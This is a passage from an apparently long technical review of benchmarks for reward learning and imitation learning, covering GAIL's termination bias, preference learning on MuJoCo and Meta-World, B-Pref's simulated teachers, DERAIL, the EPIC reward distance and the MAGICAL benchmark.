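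Where success means finishing quickly, the same bias does harm. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a halfway point and a goal. The expert walks straight from start to goal in two steps. Suppose the agent walks to the halfway point, returns to the start, and only then goes to the goal. A fully trained discriminator would output 0.5 for the step from the start to the halfway point, which makes up half of the steps on both routes. It would output 2/3 for the final step, which is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. The rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns

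0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

and the detour earns

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The agent gains by going back because it can then collect the first reward twice. Kostrikov and colleagues found the same failure with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations, and an agent trained on the always-positive reward failed completely.

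Ordinary GAIL in effect assigns zero reward to everything after an episode ends. To correct this, Kostrikov and colleagues added an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends, and learned its reward from the demonstrations, as for any other state. If experts end their episodes early, the discriminator classifies this state as expert-like and the agent is rewarded for being in it. With this change, the arm learned quickly from the same people's demonstrations.

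*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias, and argues that a reward that can be positive or negative avoids both. Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that such a reward was not enough in one method, AIRL. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the clumsy agent, so nearly every step earns a negative reward and the agent learns to end the episode before it learns anything else.

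### Seven hundred comparisons and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested preference learning on eight MuJoCo tasks from OpenAI Gym, including Hopper, Walker, Ant and a simple pendulum. As in the Atari games, they replaced the end of an episode with a penalty, so that the ending would not reveal information about the task. They also removed the penalty for effort from the hidden reward, because a person watching a video cannot see how hard a motor is working.

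With 700 answers from a simulated teacher, the agent came close to one trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400, it did slightly better than that agent. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually leads to reward. Depending on the task, answers from people ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on Ant, where they were clearly better. The contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this guided the agent better than the small bonus for uprightness in the original reward.

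A constant reward cannot explain these scores, so they are better evidence than GAIL's scores on Hopper. But the contractors were again judging by a goal they had been given. For Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the middle of the robot moved further to the right, and to use its height to break ties, which is the standard reward put into words. The experiment shows that 700 judgements can teach the agent that goal, but it does not show how well the method would work for a goal that the task was not built around.

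Christiano and colleagues taught the simulated robot Hopper to do backflips repeatedly, landing upright each time. To train it, they compared about 900 pairs of clips themselves, which took less than an hour. In another experiment, they used 800 comparisons to teach HalfCheetah to run forward on one leg.

The backflip tests more than recovery of the standard reward because nothing in the environment encourages a flip. Hopper normally rewards forward speed and counts tipping over as failure. With the same body and physics, the robot learned to run or flip depending on which people asked for, so only their answers can explain the difference. The one-legged run is weaker evidence because it mostly requires ordinary running.

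This evidence also has limits. There was no reward function to provide a score, and Christiano and colleagues offered videos rather than a success rate. The people who compared the clips had designed the method, and may have known which answers would help it. As with the Atari annotators, some answers may also have been reward shaping, since a person who wants a flip can favour clips in which the robot leans back, long before it manages one. Counting successful flips and having contractors compare the clips instead of the designers would have made this a benchmark rather than a demonstration.

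### Fifty tasks, one at a time

Meta-World's tasks involve handling objects rather than running. A simulated Sawyer, a one-armed industrial robot, works at a table on 50 tasks, such as opening a door, pressing a button, sliding a plate or inserting a peg. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes Meta-World as widely used in both ordinary and preference-based reinforcement learning, for training on single tasks and on several at once.

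An agent that had to discover which of 50 equally likely tasks a person wanted would start with log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, of uncertainty. Few experiments put an agent in that position, because most train a new agent for each task. *SENIOR* (2025), which proposes a better way to choose comparisons and explore, uses six tasks: opening, locking and unlocking a door, opening and closing a window, and pressing a handle. The scene usually narrows down the goal. For example, the window starts closed when the task is to open it and open when the task is to close it, so an agent that tended to move things as far as they would go might do well at both.

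Other experiments give the agent its goal. *PAWS* (2026) tests preference learning on ten Meta-World tasks in which the target position varies between episodes, but the observation includes the target, so the comparisons only have to teach the agent to bring the object there. Kostrikov and colleagues did something similar with their robot arm, whose observation contained a code for the block it should reach. Researchers who train one agent on many Meta-World tasks commonly give it a similar code for the task. When an agent has been given its goal, it may still fail for lack of skill. In *PAWS*, an earlier method called DPPO succeeded in between 1 and 35 per cent of attempts, depending on the task, even though the observation included the target.

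Testing on a new task does not necessarily change this. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model on three tasks that involve pushing or lifting an object, two of them with a wall in the way, using 2,000 comparisons per task, each with a reason for the choice. The reward model then guides an agent on a task it was not trained on, and does so better than the alternatives. But the learner gets no comparisons for the new task, so it cannot use them to identify that task. The experiment measures how well a reward carries over once the task is fixed.

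With small changes, Meta-World could test task inference. An experimenter could start the window half open and simulate one teacher who wants it open and another who wants it shut. Putting a door, a drawer and a button on the same table would create more possible tasks.

### B-Pref and its imperfect teachers

By 2021, researchers were testing preference learning on many of these tasks but had no agreed way to compare methods. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) proposed *B-Pref*, a benchmark with four tasks. In two, from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection built on MuJoCo, a two-legged or four-legged robot must walk. In the other two, from Meta-World, the arm must either press a button or sweep an object into a hole.

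B-Pref reused existing tasks and added simulated teachers that make some of the errors people make. Earlier simulated teachers always chose the clip with the higher hidden reward. A B-Pref teacher is a program that takes two clips, A and B, and goes through four steps.

1. It adds up the hidden reward in each clip. If the larger total is below a threshold δ_skip, it discards the question, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth having.
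2. If the totals differ by less than δ_equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks A with the probability given below.
4. With probability ε, it reports the opposite of its choice.

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × S_A) / (exp(β × S_A) + exp(β × S_B))

S = Σ γ^(H−t) × r_t

Here r_t is the hidden reward at step t, H is the number of steps in the clip, and S_A and S_B are the weighted totals for the two clips. When γ is 1, all steps count equally. A smaller γ makes the teacher short-sighted, so the end of the clip counts for more than the beginning. β is again the teacher's reliability. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always prefers the clip with the higher total.

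Take two clips of three steps each. Clip A earns 1, 1 and 0, and clip B earns 0, 0.5 and 1. Let β = 1, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, δ_skip = 0.5 and δ_equal = 0.2. The totals are 2 and 1.5. The larger exceeds 0.5 and they differ by more than 0.2, so the teacher gives an answer. The weights for the three steps are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which gives

S_A = 0.25 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.75

S_B = 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

The probability of choosing A is therefore 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or 0.38. Mistakes raise this to 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 0.62, or 0.40. The teacher therefore picks B six times out of ten, mainly because clip B ends well, while a perfect teacher would always pick A. With γ = 1 and everything else unchanged, this teacher would pick A six times out of ten.

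Lee and colleagues tested the errors separately, though their program can combine them. They compared a perfect teacher with five others that each had one flaw: β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, a tendency to skip or a tendency to declare ties. Even a teacher with γ = 0.9 is quite short-sighted in the walking tasks, where clips last 50 steps and the first step counts for about 0.6 per cent as much as the last. The thresholds for skipping and ties rise as the agent improves, because each is a tenth of the reward that the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip.

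### What B-Pref found

Lee and colleagues compared PrefPPO, which is the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, with PEBBLE. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores as many different states as it can without any task reward, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. PEBBLE also keeps old experience and recalculates the rewards in it whenever the reward model changes. For a fair comparison, Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same exploration period. On the walking tasks, the score is the agent's true reward divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. On the Meta-World tasks, it is the success rate. Each result summarises ten runs.

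PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most settings, and by the widest margin on the two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well when the teacher was perfect, skipped questions or declared ties, but often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, either because β was 1 or because one answer in ten was reversed. Training the reward model to be less confident in each answer, a standard precaution, barely helped.

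On the four-legged robot, teachers who skipped questions or declared ties led to better results than the perfect teacher. A perfect teacher has to name a winner even when the clips barely differ, so the reward model learns from a distinction that hardly matters. On the same robot, asking about pairs on which the model was uncertain worked better than asking at random, although it produced more ties. Choosing questions to cover as many situations as possible worked no better than choosing at random.

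These findings are more about how efficiently a method uses answers and how well it tolerates bad ones than about task inference. Lee and colleagues did not report a no-feedback baseline, and dividing by the true-reward agent's score does not replace one. On that scale, the agent with the constant reward would have scored 0.28 on Hopper without any feedback. The walking tasks in B-Pref do not end when the robot falls, so they do not leak information about the task in that way. But PEBBLE's agent practises moving before the first question, and some of its later score may come from that practice.

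### Tuning on the hidden reward

Simulated teachers make experiments of this size possible. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer each of Christiano and colleagues' questions. B-Pref allows up to 20,000 answers for a Meta-World task, which would take a person 22 hours at four seconds each, and ten runs would take more than 200. Simulated teachers also let researchers vary one kind of error while holding everything else constant. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports Meta-World results that hold up when 10 per cent of answers are wrong and get worse at 15 per cent. Its method learns a correction to a rough reward that the experimenter supplies in advance, which helps to explain why it tolerates errors that harm the performance of the algorithms in B-Pref. The rough reward also gives the agent some of the information that the comparisons are supposed to provide.

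The reward is hidden only from the agent, so the experimenter can still use it to choose the learning rate, the size of the networks or the number of questions per session. Someone who applies the method to a real task has no reward function to tune against, so a score obtained after such tuning overstates the performance they can expect.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned all settings of every algorithm separately for each environment, presumably by the true return or success rate, since these were their measures of performance. For PrefPPO on Meta-World, they chose from four intervals between question sessions and five numbers of questions per session, which makes 20 combinations. A user without the hidden reward would need people to answer thousands of questions for each combination and then judge the 20 trained agents. The tuning is feedback about the task too, but the stated question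 budget doesn't include it.

Luck adds to the problem. Suppose all 20 combinations are equally good, with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 between runs. If the experimenter tries each once and keeps the best, that run will score about 69 on average. New runs with the chosen settings would remove this bonus, but not the advantage of having fitted the settings to the task.

The objection is weaker when two algorithms are compared after equal opportunity for tuning, although a fragile algorithm gains more from tuning than a robust one, and its fragility would matter most to a user. The objection also applies less to Christiano and colleagues. For the robots, they took settings known to work for ordinary reinforcement learning and adjusted only the one that controls how much the agent explores. They used the same settings for the backflip as for the other tasks, and there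 was no hidden reward for flips to tune them on. A benchmark could adopt this procedure by letting researchers tune on some tasks and revealing the hidden reward of the others only once, at the end.

### The suites in 2025 and 2026

These suites are still in use despite the leaks and the tuning. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) tests a new method for inverse reinforcement learning on MuJoCo tasks and on D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories that includes many from the same robots. It compares the method with, among others, the one Kostrikov and colleagues proposed in 2018. Preference-learning studies now mostly use Meta-World, usually with a teacher that reads the environment's reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* instead uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to compare camera images in place of a person.

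*SENIOR* gives speed as its reason for using a scripted teacher, and treats training on the true reward as the upper limit of what learning from preferences can achieve. Earlier results contradict that limit. With 1,400 simulated answers, Christiano and colleagues' agents slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward, and on Ant, human answers led to better performance than simulated ones.

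*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares answers from people and programs by training the same method on fixed recordings with each. The results suggest that the two sources are often interchangeable on these tasks. The human answers for Hopper and Walker came from an existing collection, and four people without a background in robotics supplied those for Meta-World. Higher scores are better, and each is an average over five runs.

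| Recordings | Scripted teacher | Human teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Door Open | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer Open | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate Slide | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep Into | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The method scores three points lower on average with data from people than with scripted data, and most of the drop comes from one set of Walker recordings. Plate Slide and Sweep Into have the same score with scripted data and the same spread between runs, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

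Similar scores do not prove that the people and the program taught the agent the same thing. The "medium-expert" recordings mix the runs of a half-trained agent with those of an expert, so they contain plenty of skilled running to copy. Shin and colleagues found a set of Hopper recordings on which a constant reward did slightly better than the true one. If almost any reward works on such data, human and simulated answers will produce equal scores even if they disagree. The comparison needs a third column for an agent trained without any preferences.

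People's answers may also match a program's because the tasks leave little to disagree about. In the Atari games, human answers departed from the score when annotators cared about something it ignored, such as staying alive in Montezuma's Revenge. There are fewer such differences in a drawer-opening task because people readily agree on what an open drawer looks like, though someone might still object to an arm that slams it. To test whether a method can learn such a preference, an experimenter would have to let some participants ask for a gentle pull and others for a fast one, then check whether their agents open the same drawer differently.

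## Small diagnostic worlds with a known reward

When an agent fails in Meta-World or on Atari, the cause is hard to find. The reward model may be wrong, the agent may have explored too little, or the program may contain a bug. Researchers therefore also test reward learning in very small worlds, some with only three or four states. They write the reward themselves, so they can often compute the best behaviour exactly. If a world contains only one difficulty, a failure there has few possible causes.

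In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) published ten such tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or comparisons. They liken the tasks to unit tests, the short checks that programmers run on one part of a program at a time.

| Task | What the agent should do | What the task tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take the safe route to a goal worth 1, not a shortcut that leads half the time to a state worth −100 | Coping with chance |
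| EarlyTerm+ | Keep the episode going, since every step earns 1 | Bias towards ending early |
| EarlyTerm− | End the episode, since every step earns −1 | Bias towards survival |
| NoisyObs | Go to the centre of a 5 × 5 grid, given its two coordinates and 20 random numbers | Ignoring noise |
| Branching | Make ten two-way choices correctly in a row | Exploration |
| Parabola | Follow a random curve by moving up or down | Continuous actions |
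| LargestSum | Pick the half of a list of 50 numbers with the larger sum | Large observations |
| InitShift | Choose between two end points that the expert never visits | A changed starting point |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a goal ten squares away on a large grid | Unfamiliar positions |
| Sort | Put four numbers in order by swapping them | Learning a rule |

Freire and colleagues tested behavioural cloning, GAIL, two older forms of IRL, and AIRL, a relative of GAIL designed to produce a reusable reward. They also tested the preference method of Christiano and colleagues with a simulated teacher. They trained each algorithm 15 times per task, for 500,000 steps each time. They gave the methods that use demonstrations the same number of steps from an optimal expert, so these methods weren't short of data. They mostly kept the default settings and did no tuning, which avoids B-Pref's problem of tuning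 on the hidden reward.

### Who passed and who failed

Of the two older forms of IRL, maximum entropy IRL did poorly on RiskyPath, as expected, while maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version that allows for chance, did well. Maximum entropy IRL assumes that a demonstrator produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the trajectory's total reward. This treats the demonstrator as able to control chance outcomes. The shortcut reaches the goal sooner when it works, so the algorithm may infer a reward that favours the gamble.

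On the EarlyTerm tasks, two of the three GAIL implementations matched the expert when survival was rewarded and did worse than random when it was not. The third did the reverse. Kostrikov and colleagues had already traced this bias for or against survival to the reward formula, and here it led implementations of GAIL to opposite results.

The preference method scored anywhere between random and perfect on the same two tasks. Every step in these tasks earns the same reward, so two clips of equal length always tie, and the agent keeps whatever reward its network started with. The comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward scale, which is the only part of the reward that matters here.

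Branching and InitShift show the limits of learning from demonstrations and from preference comparisons. In Branching, an agent that acts at random reaches the goal about once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes. A learner with demonstrations can copy the route, but the preference method often failed to find it consistently, much as it had in Montezuma's Revenge.

InitShift is a small tree with four end points worth 1, −1, −1 and 2, from left to right. The expert starts at the root and turns right twice to collect the 2. The learner starts on the left branch, where it can reach only the 1 or the first −1, and the demonstrations contain no information about which is better. Only the preference method succeeded, because it could compare the two. Several methods that attach rewards to actions did worse than random because they had learned that turning right is good. Of the ten tasks, InitShift comes closest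 to testing task inference, while most of the others test whether an algorithm can use information it already has.

Behavioural cloning matched the expert on LargestSum and ProcGoal but scored close to random on Parabola and Sort. Freire and colleagues suggest that it generalises less well to new states than methods that learn a reward. Implementation mattered here too, as one version of AIRL came close to the expert on Parabola and another did worse than random.

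### Finding and fixing a fault

The preference method's results also varied a lot between runs of the same task. Freire and colleagues found a clue to the reason in NoisyObs, where they changed the amount of noise in the observation. The average score was higher with 50 random numbers than with 5, although more noise should make the task harder. They suspected that noise helped by keeping the agent's behaviour varied.

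They propose that a feedback loop causes this. The clips for comparison come from the agent's own behaviour, and the agent tries to maximise its current estimate of the reward. Suppose it happens to reach a very good state for the first time. The network's estimate for that state is essentially random, so it is probably lower than the estimate for a fairly good state that the teacher has already approved. The agent learns to avoid the new state, and the estimate stays wrong because the teacher never sees a clip of it.

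Freire and colleagues tried three repairs. The first slowed training so that the policy stayed varied for longer. The second made the agent act at random 10 per cent of the time while recording clips for comparison. The third gave a bonus for states and actions that had rarely appeared in the comparisons. All three raised the score on Branching, though slower training helped only modestly. The novelty bonus did poorly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because the agent explored too much. Occasional random actions gave the most stable results, with scores similar to or well above the original ones on every task.

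The experiment shows that a small suite can quickly expose a side effect that would be hard to isolate in a larger environment. But Freire and colleagues used the same ten tasks to devise the repairs and to evaluate them, and they did not check whether the best repair also helps in Atari or MuJoCo.

### Two ways to score a learned reward

DERAIL scores an agent's behaviour. To score the learned reward instead, researchers usually train a new policy on it and measure regret, which is how much less true reward that policy gets than the best one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this method misleads. A correct reward can look bad because the reinforcement learner failed to optimise it, and a wrong reward can look good because the test never reaches the situations where it is wrong. For example, suppose a learned reward correctly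 ranks a plate in the dishwasher highest but wrongly ranks the floor above the table. A robot trained on it will pass every test until the dishwasher is locked and it puts the plate on the floor.

The alternative is to compare the learned reward with the true one directly, but two rewards can have very different numbers and still recommend the same behaviour. One way to produce such a pair is potential shaping. The experimenter gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for a move from s to s′ as follows:

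R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a plate can be in four states: on the table, in the robot's hand, in the dishwasher or on the floor. An episode effectively ends when the plate is in the dishwasher or on the floor. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 5 when the plate is in the hand and 0 otherwise.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Table to hand | 0 | 4.5 |
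| Hand to table | 0 | −5 |
| Hand to dishwasher | 10 | 5 |
| Hand to floor | −5 | −10 |

Every reward has changed, but lifting the plate and stowing it earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped one. Lifting and dropping it earns −4.5 under both. A robot that keeps lifting the plate and setting it down forever earns 0 under both, because each deduction cancels the bonus before it. If the plate starts in the robot's hand, shaping lowers every total by 5, so stowing it is still the best choice.

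Without the deduction for setting the plate down, the robot would never finish the job. If only the bonus of 4.5 for lifting were added to the original reward, lifting the plate and setting it down forever would earn 4.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, while stowing it would earn 13.5.

### A distance that ignores shaping

Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes shaping before it compares two rewards. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

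C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. The terms for s and s′ cancel any potential added to those states. In the plate example, lifting the plate has a standard value of 0.84 under both rewards when all four states are equally likely and the original reward is 0 for every move not in the table.

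EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of moves, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for rewards that agree up to scale, shift and shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards that have the same best route across a small grid with a cliff. If the grid is slippery, it is worth taking a small penalty under one of them to walk further from the edge. A test on the ordinary grid could not distinguish the two rewards, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

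They also prove an upper limit on regret:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K measures how poorly the chosen moves cover those that the two optimal policies make. The limit applies even in an environment with different physics, as long as the chosen moves cover the ones that matter there. But it is loose. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is at most 16 times the typical reward for one step.

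To test whether the distance predicts behaviour, Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in a maze and trained new agents on them, both in that maze and in a version with the wall moved. They also wrote a deceptive reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except for a larger reward at a spot far from the goal. The scores are average true returns over nine runs, and values closer to zero are better.

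| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | Original maze | Wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL trains a policy while it learns a reward, and in the original maze those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1. Both scores indicated successful imitation, but the learned rewards failed when used to train a new agent. Successful imitation was therefore poor evidence that AIRL had learned what the expert wanted.

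Mirage's distance depends on which moves the experimenter checks. The distances in the table use moves from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. With expert moves alone, Mirage's distance falls to 0.00005, because the expert almost never goes near the false prize.

Another weakness of EPIC, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is that its first step evaluates a learned reward on moves outside the reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate. In the plate example, the average includes a move in which the plate jumps from the table into the dishwasher. Real recordings contain no such move, so a network trained on them may not give it a sensible value.

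*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) says that scaling, shifting or shaping a reward doesn't change the best policy. For shifts, this is true only if nothing the agent does can stop the rewards. The rewards in EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− differ by a constant, so EPIC's definition treats them as equivalent, but the best behaviour in one task is the worst in the other.

### Learning from many agents in one world

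An agent's behaviour reveals little about places it never visits. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) fills these gaps with data from other agents that act in the same environment but have different goals.

1. The program learns to predict every agent's actions with one shared model. The model has four patterns of behaviour, and each agent has its own four weights for mixing them.
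2. It works backwards from each pattern to a reward that would produce it.
3. It adds up the four rewards using an agent's weights, which gives that agent's reward.

The low-rank assumption is that a few shared patterns are enough to describe everyone. If it holds, one user's response to sports videos can help predict that of another user with similar weights.

Tran and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms with coloured objects to collect, a driving simulator and a simulated recommender whose users tire of a topic after several clicks. In the largest experiment, 128 agents made 500 decisions each. They measured the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that an agent had not visited but others had. Pooling across agents gave correlations of 0.88 for driving, 0.53 for the rooms and 0.78 for the recommender, compared with 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18 for a comparable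 method that treated each agent separately. With only 100 decisions per agent, the driving correlations were 0.84 with pooling and −0.10 without it.

They tested transfer only in the recommender, where they made each user's favourite topic scarce and trained new policies on the learned rewards. Two methods that learn each reward separately lost about 17 percentage points of the best possible return for every extra 10 per cent of time spent in states the user had not visited before. The pooled method showed no clear loss.

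These results support the idea that other people's behaviour can fill gaps in a reward, but they do not remove the ambiguity of learning in a single environment. Tran and colleagues assumed that each agent's rewards for the available actions average to a known value in every state, and adjusted the true rewards to fit this rule before measuring the correlations. The rule selects one reward from all those that explain the behaviour. The experiments used only artificial agents, and real people's rewards may not fit the rule.

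### Choosing where to watch the expert

Villin and colleagues keep the reward fixed and vary the environment. Their learner first observes the expert in each available world. It then estimates in which world another demonstration would most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward, requests one there, and repeats.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues let each learner choose among ten random worlds with 20 states and five actions, and gave it 100 demonstrations. The ten worlds either differed from one another to a similar degree or included some that were very similar and some outliers. The researchers then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new worlds. The table shows the regret in the worst of these, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

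| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each world in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one world | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one world | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from seeing several worlds rather than one. Choosing which worlds to see matters mainly when they differ unevenly. A reward learned in one world transferred worse than a copied policy, which is evidence against the common argument that rewards transfer better. Rewards may transfer better only if the demonstrations come from sufficiently varied conditions.

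The fivefold reduction in demonstrations came from a second experiment, with 100 mazes, in which the learner actively chose mazes from the start. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally valuable. Limiting the benchmark to solvable mazes would therefore have removed some of the most useful ones.

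### The list of possible rewards

All these worlds depend on a list written in advance. Tran and colleagues built every true reward from four features, such as speed and distance to the next car. The learner was not given the features, but it had four patterns to capture their effects. In the mazes, Villin and colleagues' learner could assign any value to each of the 49 × 5 = 245 combinations of square and action. It was also given how random the expert's choices were.

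The list can also contain moral values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated firefighters and drivers on a road network. The program learns what each value means in practice and how much weight each agent gives it, but it starts from a set of value labels that people have already identified. If a driver cares about something missing from the set, such as avoiding the street where she once had an accident, the program has to explain her detours using the values in the set.

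A small world can still require a lot of inference. A learner has more to infer in a maze with 245 unknown numbers than in Hopper. But the maze's designers have already decided which differences between situations could matter to the person. In a real kitchen, the learner would also have to discover that a wooden bowl differs from the plates in a way their owner cares about.

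## MAGICAL: carrying the intent into a changed scene

An agent tested in the same scene as its demonstrations can succeed by copying them. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduces tests in which copying is not enough. A person demonstrates a task in one scene, and the agent must then do the same task in scenes where the objects have moved, changed colour or increased in number. One example in the paper is a household robot whose owner washes a purple cravat separately from white breeches. The robot would be of little use if it needed thirty demonstrations to learn that the owner separated them deliberately.

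Researchers had altered the test scene before, but without a common standard. In 2017, Justin Fu and colleagues trained an algorithm on demonstrations from Ant, the four-legged MuJoCo robot, and tested it on an Ant with two disabled legs. A memorised four-legged gait would not work on this robot, but a learned reward for moving forward could in principle train a new gait. Toyer and colleagues object that the goal in such tests is usually trivial, such as "run forward". The disabled Ant can show whether a learned reward still works when the body changes, but it involves little uncertainty about what the task is.

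### A world of coloured blocks

MAGICAL stands for Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control ALgorithms. A small robot with a gripper drives around a flat square two units wide. It can push blocks, which come in four shapes (square, pentagon, star and circle) and four colours. It can also drive over goal regions, coloured rectangles on the floor. The agent sees the current image and the three before it, which together cover about half a second. It picks one of 18 actions eight times a second, and each action combines driving, turning and opening or closing the gripper.

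Formally, a task has three parts:

T = (S, v^D, V)

The scoring function S gives each trajectory a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is the score for doing nothing and 1 is the score of a perfect demonstrator. Unlike a reward function, it doesn't have to assign a value to each step, and in these tasks it looks at where everything is at the end. The demonstration variant, v^D, is the one scene in which people demonstrate the task. V is the set of test variants, for which there are no demonstrations. Each variant has three parts of its own:

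v = (p₀, p_ρ, H)

Here p₀ is the distribution of starting scenes, and p_ρ is the distribution of physical properties that the agent cannot see, such as friction and motor strength. H is the number of steps in every episode, across all variants of a task. Toyer and colleagues fixed H to prevent the goal leakage that Kostrikov and colleagues had found in Hopper. An episode runs to its full length whether the robot succeeds, fails or never moves, so when it ends gives no hint about the goal.

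| Task | What the robot should do | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push the only block from the bottom right corner to the top left | 80 |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the goal region and stay there | 40 |
| MatchRegions | Push all blocks of the goal region's colour, and no others, into it | 120 |
| MakeLine | Arrange all the blocks in a line | 180 |
| FindDupe | Find a duplicate of the block in the goal region and push it in too | 100 |
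| FixColour | Push out the one block whose colour differs from its region's | 60 |
| ClusterColour | Sort the blocks into groups by colour | 320 |
| ClusterShape | Sort the blocks into groups by shape | 320 |

The score usually allows for partial success. In MatchRegions, it is the share of matching blocks that end up in the region, multiplied by 1 minus the share of blocks in the region that are wrong. If the robot brings in two of three matching blocks and one wrong block, it scores 2/3 × (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.44.

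There are seven test variants:

- **Jitter** shifts and turns the robot and all objects by up to 5 per cent of the possible range.
- **Layout** puts them in completely random positions and also changes the size of the goal regions.
- **Colour** reassigns the colours.
- **Shape** reassigns the shapes of the blocks.
- **CountPlus** changes the number of blocks, along with their shapes, colours and positions.
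- **Dynamics** slightly changes the friction and the strength of the robot's motors.
- **All** combines every change that the task allows.

The Colour and Shape variants test different things in different tasks. For example, the agent has to respond to the new colours in ClusterColour but ignore them in ClusterShape.

### What a block in a corner can mean

Suppose the block in MoveToCorner is a red square, and every demonstration shows the robot pushing it from the bottom right corner to the top left. The intended task is to push the block to the top left corner whatever it looks like. Several other tasks fit the demonstrations equally well, and each would need a different scene to distinguish it from the intended one.

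| Other task that fits | Revealing scene | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Push the red block there | The block is yellow | Colour |
| Push the square there | The block is a star | Shape |
| Repeat these motions | The block starts slightly to one side, or slides further | Jitter, Dynamics |
| Push the block to the corner opposite its start | The block starts in another corner | Layout |
| Push every block there | There are several blocks | CountPlus |

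The Colour and Jitter variants together also distinguish an agent that learned "push the red block" from one that learned "repeat these motions". If the block turns yellow but stays in place, the agent repeating the motions still succeeds, while the one looking for something red has nothing to push. If the block stays red but moves, the agent looking for red can follow it, while the one repeating the motions may miss. A good score on a single variant is therefore weak evidence that an agent learned the intended task, because an agent that learned a wrong one may score well too.

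Toyer and colleagues left Layout and CountPlus out of MoveToCorner because the demonstrations could leave a human observer unsure of the goal. If the block could start anywhere, a person who had watched the demonstrations might not know whether to move it to the top left corner or to the opposite side of the workspace. Adding more blocks would create a similar ambiguity.

Behavioural cloning did well on what remained, scoring 0.98 in the demonstration variant, 0.96 on Colour, 0.97 on Shape, 0.91 on Dynamics and 0.86 on Jitter. These scores are roughly what we would expect if the robot had learned to push any block. But a robot that repeated the demonstrated motions and nudged the block slightly off course could still score well, because a block earns full marks anywhere within about 0.71 units of the corner and half marks at 1.06 units, in a square only 2 units wide.

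### How far the copied behaviour carried

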